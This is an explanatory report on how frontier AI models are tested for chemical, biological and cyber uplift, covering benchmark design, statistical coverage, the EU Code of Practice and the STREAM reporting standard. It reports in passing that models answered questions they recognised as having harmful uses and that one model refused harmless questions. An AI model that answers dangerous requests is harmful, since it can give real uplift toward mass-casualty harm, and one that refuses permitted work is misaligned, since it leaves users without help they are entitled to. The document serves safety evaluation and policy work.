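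Even a precise result would not show how much the risk of an attack had changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold gain from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a way to make such conversions using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. The resulting figures are informed guesses, but making them requires evaluators to state how they get from a test score to a risk.

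The Forum describes a sequence in which developers start with the relative assessment, move to bottlenecks if that is inconclusive, and simulate the threat if no bottleneck remains. The method that requires the fewest resources and is least specific therefore determines which models get the narrower tests, so a model with a spike that general benchmarks miss may never get a test that could find it. The Forum suggests some exceptions to the sequence. Small models can often skip assessment, but not if they have specialised capabilities, for example from training mainly on biological sequences. A new ability to help with laboratory work may also justify thorough testing of a model that scores below the frontier overall. In practice, developers may run the methods in parallel.

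### DualChem: a scope informed by government experts

DualChem is a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement between the company and a NIST centre for AI standards (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Experts from the centre and elsewhere in the US government informed its scope and question taxonomy. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, then wrote 600 questions that could serve either legitimate research or misuse, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked each one.

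More than 30 models averaged about 50% on the benchmark. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. The benchmark therefore measures both what a model can do and whether it refuses potentially harmful questions, and an evaluator should separate the two when judging coverage.

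Government experts may know about threats that university chemists do not, so it helps that they took part in setting the scope. But outsiders cannot tell what they added or left out. The expert review is evidence that the 600 questions are good, but not that the set is complete, and Sehwag describes no separate search for missing subjects.

### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

Three papers from December 2025 describe a more elaborate design, which so far covers only bacterial threats. The research teams came from the consultancies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, and the latter also ran the crop-defence exercise with Anthropic. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into 9 broad categories of activity, which are split into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. Below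 the tasks are 1,361 queries, which are things a person might need to find out to complete a task. The lowest level consists of prompts, the exact words a tester gives a model.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that an unstructured list of questions can mislead in two ways. A model might answer only a quarter of the questions correctly, but those answers could amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, so the total score would understate the risk. Or ten or twenty questions may all depend on the same piece of knowledge, so a small improvement in a model looks like a large one. Grouping questions by task makes both problems easier to see.

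The team drafted the top levels from earlier research and asked ten biosecurity experts to check them, especially for anything missing or misconceived. The experts then listed the tasks and marked each as essential or merely helpful. They also recorded whether each task was technical or operational and how much they thought AI could contribute to it.

Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. The team included non-experts because novices ask different questions from specialists, so a benchmark written only by specialists might miss the help novices need. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts thought AI could help with it extensively. They wrote 2,991 queries. The team cut these by more than half, removing duplicates, questions that were easy to answer without AI, and questions about terrorism in general.

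The size of each category still affects the result. The largest has 279 queries and the smallest has 30, so in a simple average over all queries, the largest would count about nine times as much as the smallest, even if both contained an essential stage. Reporting by category or task avoids this, but the evaluator then has to decide how much each one matters.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) combined prompts from web-based writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks. They collected more than 7,000 candidates and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, checking quality and assessing whether a good answer would indicate real uplift. Using several sources also helps to check the task structure, because a relevant question that fits none of the 117 tasks may point to a gap.

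| | DualChem | Biothreat Benchmark Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Laboratory chemistry with legitimate and harmful uses | Bacterial threats |
| Who shaped the scope | Scale AI and US government experts | Research team and ten biosecurity experts |
| Who wrote the questions | Chemistry experts | Experts and non-experts, with additions from red teaming and older benchmarks |
| Final size | 600 questions | 1,010 prompts |
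| Check on individual questions | Review at doctoral level | Quality control and a test for uplift |
| Check for missing subjects | None described | Experts looked for gaps in the draft structure |

The second design gives better evidence of completeness, but the check was not independent because the experts who reviewed the structure also filled in its tasks. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on one model and had people grade the answers. They concluded that the method was viable and could identify the main sources of risk. A pilot on one model can show that the procedure works, but not that it covers everything important.

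*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) calls the framework an important step but objects that it still centres on tasks and has no explicit scale for how serious a case of misuse has become. *ABC-Bench* follows a similar principle with far fewer tasks. Its tasks should correspond to steps on a path to harm, so that evaluators can use them together to estimate a model's chance of completing all of the steps.

### Epoch AI's critique of biorisk tests

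A well-planned list is of limited use if the tests on it are poor. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed how eight AI companies evaluate biorisk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common public sets were largely saturated by June 2025. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the expert average that Anthropic still treats as a notable score.

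Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence of low risk but a high score is ambiguous. In one set, the model has to find an error that the question writers planted in a published protocol. An attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what barrier the test represents. WMDP, another common set, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, many of which resemble a science quiz. Its makers designed it partly for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models.

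Saturation is a particular problem for relative assessments, because a benchmark with no room for improvement tends to give the reassuring result that the new model is no more capable than the old one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that fixed benchmarks may make a threshold assessment obsolete within months, and that multiple-choice questions poorly represent open-ended threats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still used the chemistry part of WMDP, but alongside tests of harmful assistance and refusals.

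Many of the remaining tests were too opaque for outsiders to judge. In one trial with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold gain over a 25% baseline as a sign of significant additional risk. That implies a score of 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether the scale went above 100%. Ho and Berg also found that existing tests did little to measure two physical obstacles, manual laboratory skill and access to equipment. Sceptics regard these as the main reasons a chatbot would not enable an amateur to build a weapon.

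Ho and Berg give several replies to their own criticism. Question sets are the only tests that are easy to compare between companies and over time. Expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above other barriers, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. The later analysis of the 2025 trial also suggests that manual skill was not the only barrier.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Opus 4, because the tests could not rule out the danger. The two conclusions are consistent if tests are for deciding whether precautions are sensible, which takes less evidence than proving that a danger exists. Ho and Berg also suggested regular physical trials, perhaps every six months. Active Site's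 *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the large trial that summer, which was the kind of study they had in mind.

### Abilities that are not on the list

A list built from known threats may leave out an ability that nobody expected a model to have. Tu discovered how much some Claude models knew about protein sequences by testing them on harmless proteins, without starting from a threat. Ackerman and colleagues accept that a list like theirs can have gaps. As far as they know, nobody on the project has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases. A motivated attacker might think of a path they did not.

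Their framework also leaves out some abilities that experts already know about, including those of language models working with automated laboratories or with specialist AI for designing proteins. Claude's protein-design work used these combinations. The framework also leaves fuller treatment of agents for later. The team asked the experts for tasks that would remain core requirements for at least five years, which keeps the list relevant for longer but makes it less likely to include methods that new technology might make possible.

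Evaluators can catch some unexpected abilities by writing tests that ask for a safe equivalent of a result and leave the method open. A model that has found another way to reach the result may fail a test that asks only whether it knows the usual steps. With the method left open, its ability can show up as an unexpectedly high score on a stage that was already on the list. This does not help when the ability opens a path that avoids all the listed stages.

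For that case, evaluators need some tests that do not come from the threat model. The Forum keeps general knowledge benchmarks partly because they may capture jumps in capability that specialised tests miss, and it recommends that experts examine any new kind of capability directly. *ABC-Bench* recommends threat models that consider what new technology will make possible as well as past attacks. Ackerman and colleagues want red teaming alongside any benchmark. Their layered structure lets evaluators revise only the affected tasks when one of these methods finds something.

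### How much of the list to publish

Publishing a list lets more people look for gaps in it. It also lets people compare developers and makes it harder for a company to test too little. Ho and Berg think companies may have an incentive to test too little, since finding a dangerous ability means extra safeguards and delay.

But publishing a detailed list can be dangerous. Ackerman and colleagues describe their framework as open to criticism from other researchers, yet they withhold the ordered list of 117 tasks because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They also removed details from four of the nine categories after a hazard review. Researchers with a record of work on AI safety can request the full structure. Exact questions, if published, may also end up in training data and make later scores meaningless.

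Secrecy is much harder to justify for information about how evaluators did the work. Ho and Berg point out that companies often omit details that seem unlikely to help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores, the elicitation methods and who did the red teaming. A developer could also publish how it chose its subdomains, how many experts took part, what fields they came from and how many stages it tested. Reporting standards could require all of these details without requiring developers to disclose any test questions.

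Such facts let outsiders judge the effort but not whether the list is complete. Knowing that there are 117 tasks, for example, doesn't show whether any are missing. To check that, someone has to see the whole list, and Ho and Berg suggest that outside bodies such as AISI and SecureBio may deserve more trust than the companies' own evaluators.

A second group of experts could also list tasks without seeing the first group's list. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many tasks both groups had missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one group lists 100 tasks and the other 90, and 75 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 90 / 75 = 120. Together the groups have found 115, so about five are missing. The true number is probably higher, since experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The developer could publish these counts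 without naming any task.

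## Finding gaps from test results, and the number of questions it takes

An evaluator can also look for gaps without a list of threats. Developers already have results from many thousands of test questions, and software can search them for groups of questions on which the model did much better or worse than average, including groups that nobody thought to define. This might find an ability that experts working backwards from a harm would not have listed. But it only works for subjects that the tests include, and it takes a lot of questions.

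### Sorting questions by a model's internal concepts

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions by a model's internal activity as it reads them. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret individually because each contributes to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dates or legal reasoning. Another language model labels each feature after reading passages that strongly activate it. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, contains more than 45,000 concepts.

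The method first measures how active each concept is in each question, averaged over the tokens so that long questions do not count for more. To score coverage, it adds up a concept's activity across a benchmark and divides by the average for all concepts. A value of 1 means average coverage, and a concept with a value near 0 across the whole set of benchmarks counts as missing. To score the model, it averages the model's results and gives more weight to questions in which the concept is more active:

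score for a concept = Σ (result on question × activity of concept) / Σ (activity of concept)

Suppose a concept has activities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. The model's plain accuracy is 67%, but its score for the concept is 40%, because it failed the question that involved the concept most.

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models with roughly two to eight billion parameters. Their main set of ten benchmarks tested factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and bias. For Llama, these benchmarks covered concepts very unevenly. English football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing, including regulatory compliance and an assistant's explanations of its own limits. In SWE-Bench, a separate test of repairing Python software, computer security was among the least-covered concepts.

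A benchmark can omit a concept without being flawed. An AI judge considered only 5% to 35% of Llama's concepts relevant to any one benchmark, so someone still has to decide which missing concepts matter.

Llama did best on concepts related to programming and helpfulness. It did worst on some concepts related to time, palindromes, addition and politely refusing requests. Earlier research had reported several of these weaknesses, which is modest evidence that the method finds real ones.

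The labels can be misleading. One of Llama's weak concepts was adjusting the contrast of images, although Llama handles only text. Photo-editing scripts and tutorials had activated the concept. A low score means that the model did badly on questions containing a certain kind of text, not necessarily that it lacks the skill in the label. Those questions may also be harder, and the method does not correct for difficulty.

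### Checks on the concept scores

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions. Llama's performance scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the 100 samples share most of their questions, so the scores are less stable than this figure suggests. For a simple average, leaving out a fifth of the questions produces only half the standard deviation that drawing a completely new set would.

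They also replaced Llama's autoencoder with one made for another model, Gemma 2 2B, and found similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. So although outsiders cannot read a closed model's internal activity, they could run the questions through an open model to find the concepts, then combine these with the closed model's results. This would miss any concept that only the closed model had learned.

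Bohacek and colleagues also tested a suspected weakness directly. Qwen3-4B had scored poorly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they gave it a logic problem ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It succeeded eight times without the names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no version with English names, so the drop could come from using any names at all. Matched questions are a good way to test a suspected gap, but this test needed more problems and a better comparison.

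### Sorting questions by skill

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by the skill they require, which needs no access to a model's internal activity. A language model first describes the skill that each question tests. Software then groups questions with similar descriptions and keeps dividing the groups until each branch of the resulting tree ends in a single question. The language model names each group after the skills inside it. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about using trigonometry in geometry.

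EvalTree tests whether a model's accuracy in a group is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a broad group as a weakness only if every large enough subgroup is also weak. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at one part of it, the search moves down the tree to find the weak part. The same procedure can be used to find strengths, which an evaluator searching for spikes would need.

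Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Zeng and colleagues created synthetic test results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses they had chosen. EvalTree generally identified those weaknesses better than two earlier methods.

One apparent weakness in GPT-4 turned out to be a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much less capable models on a group of questions about sensitive communication. Many of these questions were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

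Questions that seem to require similar skills may not be similarly hard for models. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses models' results to group questions. At each step, a language model uses the questions and correct answers to propose ten ways to divide them. TIDE chooses the division that best combines consistent results for each model within groups with clear differences between models. It also favours groups of similar size and requires at least 100 questions in each.

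A weakness that disappears on new questions of the same kind was probably not real. Chen and colleagues built the groups from half of their questions and checked them on the other half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, TIDE ranked the weaknesses in much the same order in both halves, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 for five models, while EvalTree's ranged from −0.87 to 0.42. However, rankings of only a few groups are noisy, and TIDE's developers ran the comparison themselves.

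TIDE also found large differences between models with similar overall scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but 19 points apart on anatomy. On a reading test, GPT-5.4 scored within a point of GPT-5.2 overall but 41 points lower on calculations with large numbers. These are the largest of many gaps, so chance has probably inflated them. But even half of a 41-point drop would matter to a developer who wanted to give a new version its predecessor's risk rating.

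The label on a group of questions can also be wrong. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly pairs similar questions and writes a one-sentence label that should be true of both. On a scale where 100 means that everything in a label applies to the questions under it, its labels scored 41.7 and EvalTree's scored 22.6, so an evaluator should read the questions in a group before deciding what the gap is.

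Many questions also need several skills, which a tree with one place for each question cannot represent. *SkillEval* (2026) instead links each question to the skills it needs and uses a method from educational testing to estimate a model's level in each skill.

### Subjects that no test includes

Searching test results cannot reveal a model's ability in a subject that no test covers. A skill tree would have no branch for that subject. The concept-based method could show that the subject was missing if its dictionary contained the concept, but not whether the model was good or bad at it. For example, if none of a developer's benchmarks contained protein sequences, the benchmark scores could not have revealed what Tu found.

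Saturated benchmarks have a similar limit, since their scores barely rise when models improve further. Searching old results is therefore useful, but it cannot replace choosing subdomains from a threat model.

### The cost of dividing a test

Whichever method an evaluator uses to choose subdomains, each one needs enough questions. A model's score is an estimate of how it would do on all questions of the same kind. If it answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% interval around that share is approximately:

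±1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

At 50% accuracy, 300 questions give an interval of about ±6 percentage points. Splitting them over ten subdomains leaves 30 questions in each and widens the interval to ±18 points, so a score of 50% could reflect a true rate from 32% to 68%. Keeping the interval at ±6 points in all ten subdomains would take 3,000 questions.

| Questions per subdomain | 95% interval at 50% accuracy | Highest plausible success rate if the model never succeeds | Total for 20 subdomains |
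|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 26% | 200 |
| 30 | ±18 points | 10% | 600 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% | 2,000 |
| 300 | ±6 points | 1% | 6,000 |

The third column matters most for bottleneck arguments, which depend on a model being unable to do something. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 30 of 30 attempts about 4% of the time. Thirty failures therefore cannot rule out a success rate near 10%, and that rate may be enough for a user who can keep trying. When every attempt fails, the highest success rate that the results cannot rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

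DualChem's 600 questions would be enough to test 20 subdomains with 30 questions each. Software can mark thousands of short answers, but a developer could not ask specialists to grade thousands of research plans before each release. Testing many narrow subdomains is therefore hardest for the open-ended work on which Anthropic's CB-2 decision depended.

A test with an interval of ±10 points can still miss a ten-point gap. With 100 questions, it would miss a true gap of ten points from a known 50% baseline about half the time. Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 200 questions.

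### False alarms

Testing many subdomains also produces false alarms. If the model has no real gaps, an evaluator who tests 20 subdomains at the usual 5% significance level will get one false alarm on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 questions per subdomain, a score would then have to differ from an expected 50% by about 28 points instead of 18 to count as a gap. This prevents most false alarms but misses more real gaps, which is a bad tradeoff if a missed spike could cause serious harm.

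EvalTree makes no such correction, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to account for this when they choose the threshold. The problem is much larger with a dictionary of 45,000 concepts, where testing each concept separately at the 5% level would produce about 2,250 false alarms. Bohacek and colleagues mainly look at the highest and lowest scores, but some concepts will reach the extremes of such a long ranking by chance.

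Retesting with new questions is often a better solution. Suppose an evaluator screens 20 subdomains with 30 questions each, then retests only the suspicious ones with 300 new questions each. If there are no real gaps, this takes about 900 questions on average, compared with 6,000 for testing every subdomain with 300 questions, and the retest reduces the expected number of false alarms from 1 to 0.05. However, the first stage would miss a real gap of 18 points about half the time.

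More questions do not help if the evaluator chooses them in a biased way. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) demonstrated this with people's ratings of AI responses. In its samples, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others. As the samples grew, the error in the estimate of average satisfaction persisted, and the 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often.

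Red teamers also choose their questions selectively, following up the most promising leads. This helps them find spikes, but it makes their results a poor estimate of how often a model succeeds.

### Pooling results across subdomains

Results from related subdomains can make up for some of the missing questions. If a model scores about 50% in 19 subdomains and 90% in the twentieth, the high score may be partly luck, especially if it comes from a short test. Pooling methods allow for this by moving each score towards a shared estimate:

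pooled estimate = w × subdomain's own score + (1 − w) × shared estimate

w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's true ability across subdomains, and d is the variance caused by testing only a sample of questions. A subdomain with many questions has a small d, so its estimate stays close to its own score. The shared estimate can be a simple average or a prediction from other information. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools subdomains only within the same domain, so a model's chemistry results would not affect its biology estimates.

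Suppose a model averages 50%, its true ability varies between subdomains with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each subdomain has 30 questions. The weight w is then about 0.55. Pooling narrows the interval in each subdomain from ±18 points to ±13, about the same as using 55 questions per subdomain without pooling.

Yet the same calculation turns a score of 90% into a pooled estimate of 72%. If the dangerous level were 80% and the spike were real, pooling would have hidden it. With 300 questions in that subdomain, the estimate would be 87%. Pooling reduces errors on average because most extreme scores from short tests are partly luck. But it assumes that abilities cluster around the shared estimate, which may be false if a developer has trained the model heavily in one field.

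Kawano and colleagues tested pooling on 9,324 questions that Microsoft's Phi-4 had already answered, so they knew its true accuracy in each of 34 types of task. They estimated those accuracies from only 932 questions, about 27 per type. Without pooling, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points, and simple pooling barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the pooling used information on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and which types of task were related. Matching that without pooling would have taken nearly twice as many questions.

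Earlier models' results predict the results of a similar new model well, but they are poor at predicting a spike in capability that none of the earlier models had. A prediction method can also have a low average error over 34 types of task and still be badly wrong about one.

Pooling can also help reveal a real difference. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which two models really differ, but a standard interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. One of the three tasks has few questions, and pooling reduces the noise from that task.

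Reporting the raw score beside the pooled estimate lets an evaluator keep these benefits without hiding a spike. If the raw score is high, the evaluator should test that subdomain with more questions, even if the pooled estimate looks safe.

### Right once or right every time

Whether a model has a gap can also depend on how many tries it gets. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions of the same task. From six tries at every question, they estimated how often a model would succeed with four tries at each version, or 16 per family.

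| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One try at one question | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| At least one of 16 tries right | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| All 16 tries right | 92.4% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right. Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind when all 16 had to be right. About four points of its shortfall came from refusing harmless questions.

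If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because they tended to fail the same few questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Some of these gaps are narrower than any practical subdomain. When one of the top 12 models made a mistake in a family, it usually answered the other three versions correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. Dividing a subject more finely would not have predicted which version they would fail.

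Poor consistency can also result from weak elicitation. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for succeeding on all 16 tries rose from 35% to 68%, while its score for succeeding at least once was already above 99%.

Repeated tries are no substitute for different questions. The test has 72 questions on reasoning and language, so six tries at each produce 432 answers per model. But the questions belong to only 18 families, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 88.9% for getting all 16 tries right has an interval from 72% to 100%. The questions were also chosen to be difficult. Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores do not show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

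The right measure for a risk evaluation depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. Someone developing a software exploit can run each attempt to see if it works, so one success in 16 may be enough. A novice following a laboratory plan may not be able to spot a mistake, and so may need the model to be right every time.

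## What rules and reporting standards require on coverage

A rule can require developers to test certain subdomains, or only to disclose which ones they tested. A developer could satisfy a disclosure rule after running a single narrow test, as long as it reported this honestly. A coverage rule would require it to test all the specified subdomains, but not necessarily to publish anything. The EU's rules include both kinds of requirement, while STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, concerns only disclosure.

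### The EU Code and the law behind it

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on the few companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice that these companies can use to show they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

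Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act binds them either way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

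### What signatories must test

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, with an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail.

The Code is less definite about subdomains. Its examples of cyber offence include finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, but not cryptanalysis. A signatory could test every skill in those examples without checking whether its model can break a cipher. The list is illustrative, so the European AI Office, which assesses compliance, could still decide that the tests were not appropriate for the risk.

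Signatories to the Code must base their tests on wider research, such as literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts. This resembles choosing subdomains from a threat model. Signatories must also do open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement is the Code's most likely to reveal a spike that nobody predicted. But the Code sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing and does not say which fields it should cover, and testing in virology would not reveal a spike in cryptography.

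The Code is more demanding about the quality of each test. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skillfully as the people they expect to misuse it, and must give it the tools it is likely to have in use. An evaluation of protein design would therefore almost certainly need to include specialist design programs. The Code also lists large enough samples and statistical power as examples of good practice, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These provisions improve the testing of a subdomain once someone has chosen to test it.

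### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when they judge the risk.

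The Code does not require outside evaluators to choose their own subdomains. If they only repeat the developer's tests, they can catch mistakes in the scores but cannot find risks in subdomains the developer left out.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access would help when refusals or safeguards interfere with legitimate tests, as they did for Tu and *CryptanalysisBench*. But not everyone can get it, because developers select the evaluators using criteria that they publish themselves.

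### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The exemption for similarly safe models works much like the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment. A developer first needs a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model (the Code treats this condition as met for the developer's own models) and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

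A model released before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. This probably matters little for new frontier models, which would easily outscore models of that age, but it could matter for small models.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time. The new model qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

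- **Scenarios:** the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- **Benchmarks:** the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- **Known differences:** the developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

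Light-weight benchmarks can therefore support the claim but not establish it alone. They must also be relevant to the risk and at least state of the art, which rules out saturated tests and general tests with no clear link to the harm. Because the condition applies to every score, a developer could not rely on an average or a general capability index. A finding that a model is "not more capable overall", as Anthropic wrote of Opus 5, would not be enough without the narrower results. But the Code does not specify how many benchmarks a developer needs or which subdomains they must cover.

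The condition is also hard to apply statistically. Suppose a new model and an existing one are equally capable and take nine independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the new model has a 99.8% chance of scoring higher on at least one benchmark by luck, so the condition needs some allowance for error. On a 300-question benchmark where both models score about 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them is about ±8 points if their errors are independent. Narrowing it to ±2 points would take about 4,800 questions.

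The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for such uncertainty, so a noisy result should count against the exemption. To qualify, a developer with small benchmarks would then need the new model to score clearly below the reference. If a developer instead treated every statistically insignificant gain as negligible, using fewer test questions would make the exemption easier to get.

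The Code also appears to limit how far small gains can build up over several versions, because a reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped parts of the assessment under the exemption would not seem to qualify as a reference.

### A gain that the benchmarks miss

Suppose that model A from the opening example is the reference for model C, which is slightly less capable than A in nine subdomains but dangerously capable in the tenth. The developer has a benchmark for each of the first nine but none for the tenth. C scores lower than A on every benchmark, so it meets the condition on benchmarks.

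Whether C gets the exemption then depends on what its developer knows. If the developer's researchers had noticed the gain, C would fail the condition on known differences. It should also fail that condition if the developer had added a large amount of training data on the tenth subdomain, because a gain there would be foreseeable. It would fail the condition on scenarios if the developer foresaw that skill in the tenth subdomain would open a materially different path to harm. C would qualify if the gain surprised everyone.

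C's developer would then not have to use outside evaluators before release or give them access afterwards. It would also not have to publish a summary of its report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The exemption removes the checks by people who might have looked beyond the nine benchmarks, though several other provisions would still apply.

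| Provision | How it could reveal the gain | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing before release | Testers may try tasks from the tenth subdomain | The Code does not say how much to do or in which fields |
| Report to the AI Office | Officials may notice that no benchmark covers the subdomain | They may not know that it matters |
| Lighter tests throughout the model's life | An unexpected result can lead to a broader assessment | Repeating the same nine benchmarks would find nothing |
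| Monitoring after release | Users or independent researchers may discover the ability | Someone may misuse it first |

The report to the AI Office is probably the best safeguard on this list that does not depend on luck. In it, the developer must justify its use of the exemption, describe its tests, supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. But the Code does not require the developer to list relevant subdomains it left untested, so officials would have to work out that the tenth subdomain was missing.

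C would keep the exemption until the developer learned of the gain. The developer would then have to update its report and repeat the full risk assessment within a reasonable time. If it found the risk unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive details. Outsiders therefore still depend on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

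*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for those disclosures. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat a test addresses, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A developer should report, for example, how many questions a benchmark contains and what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

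The standard's checklist has no criterion on whether the benchmarks together cover the relevant subdomains. A developer could meet every applicable criterion by documenting one benchmark very well. The standard also leaves out red teaming and uplift trials, so it would not have applied to the expert judgements behind the Mythos 5.1 decision. It can still help readers assess coverage, because the developer has to explain which capabilities and threat model each test concerns. Readers can compare those explanations with a list of the threat model's stages to see which stages have no test.

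### What three reports from 2025 disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives that depend on whether people or software grade a test, and Reed and colleagues counted 23. Eight of these were each fully met by at least one report for at least one benchmark, another eight were partly met at best, and the remaining seven were not met by any report.

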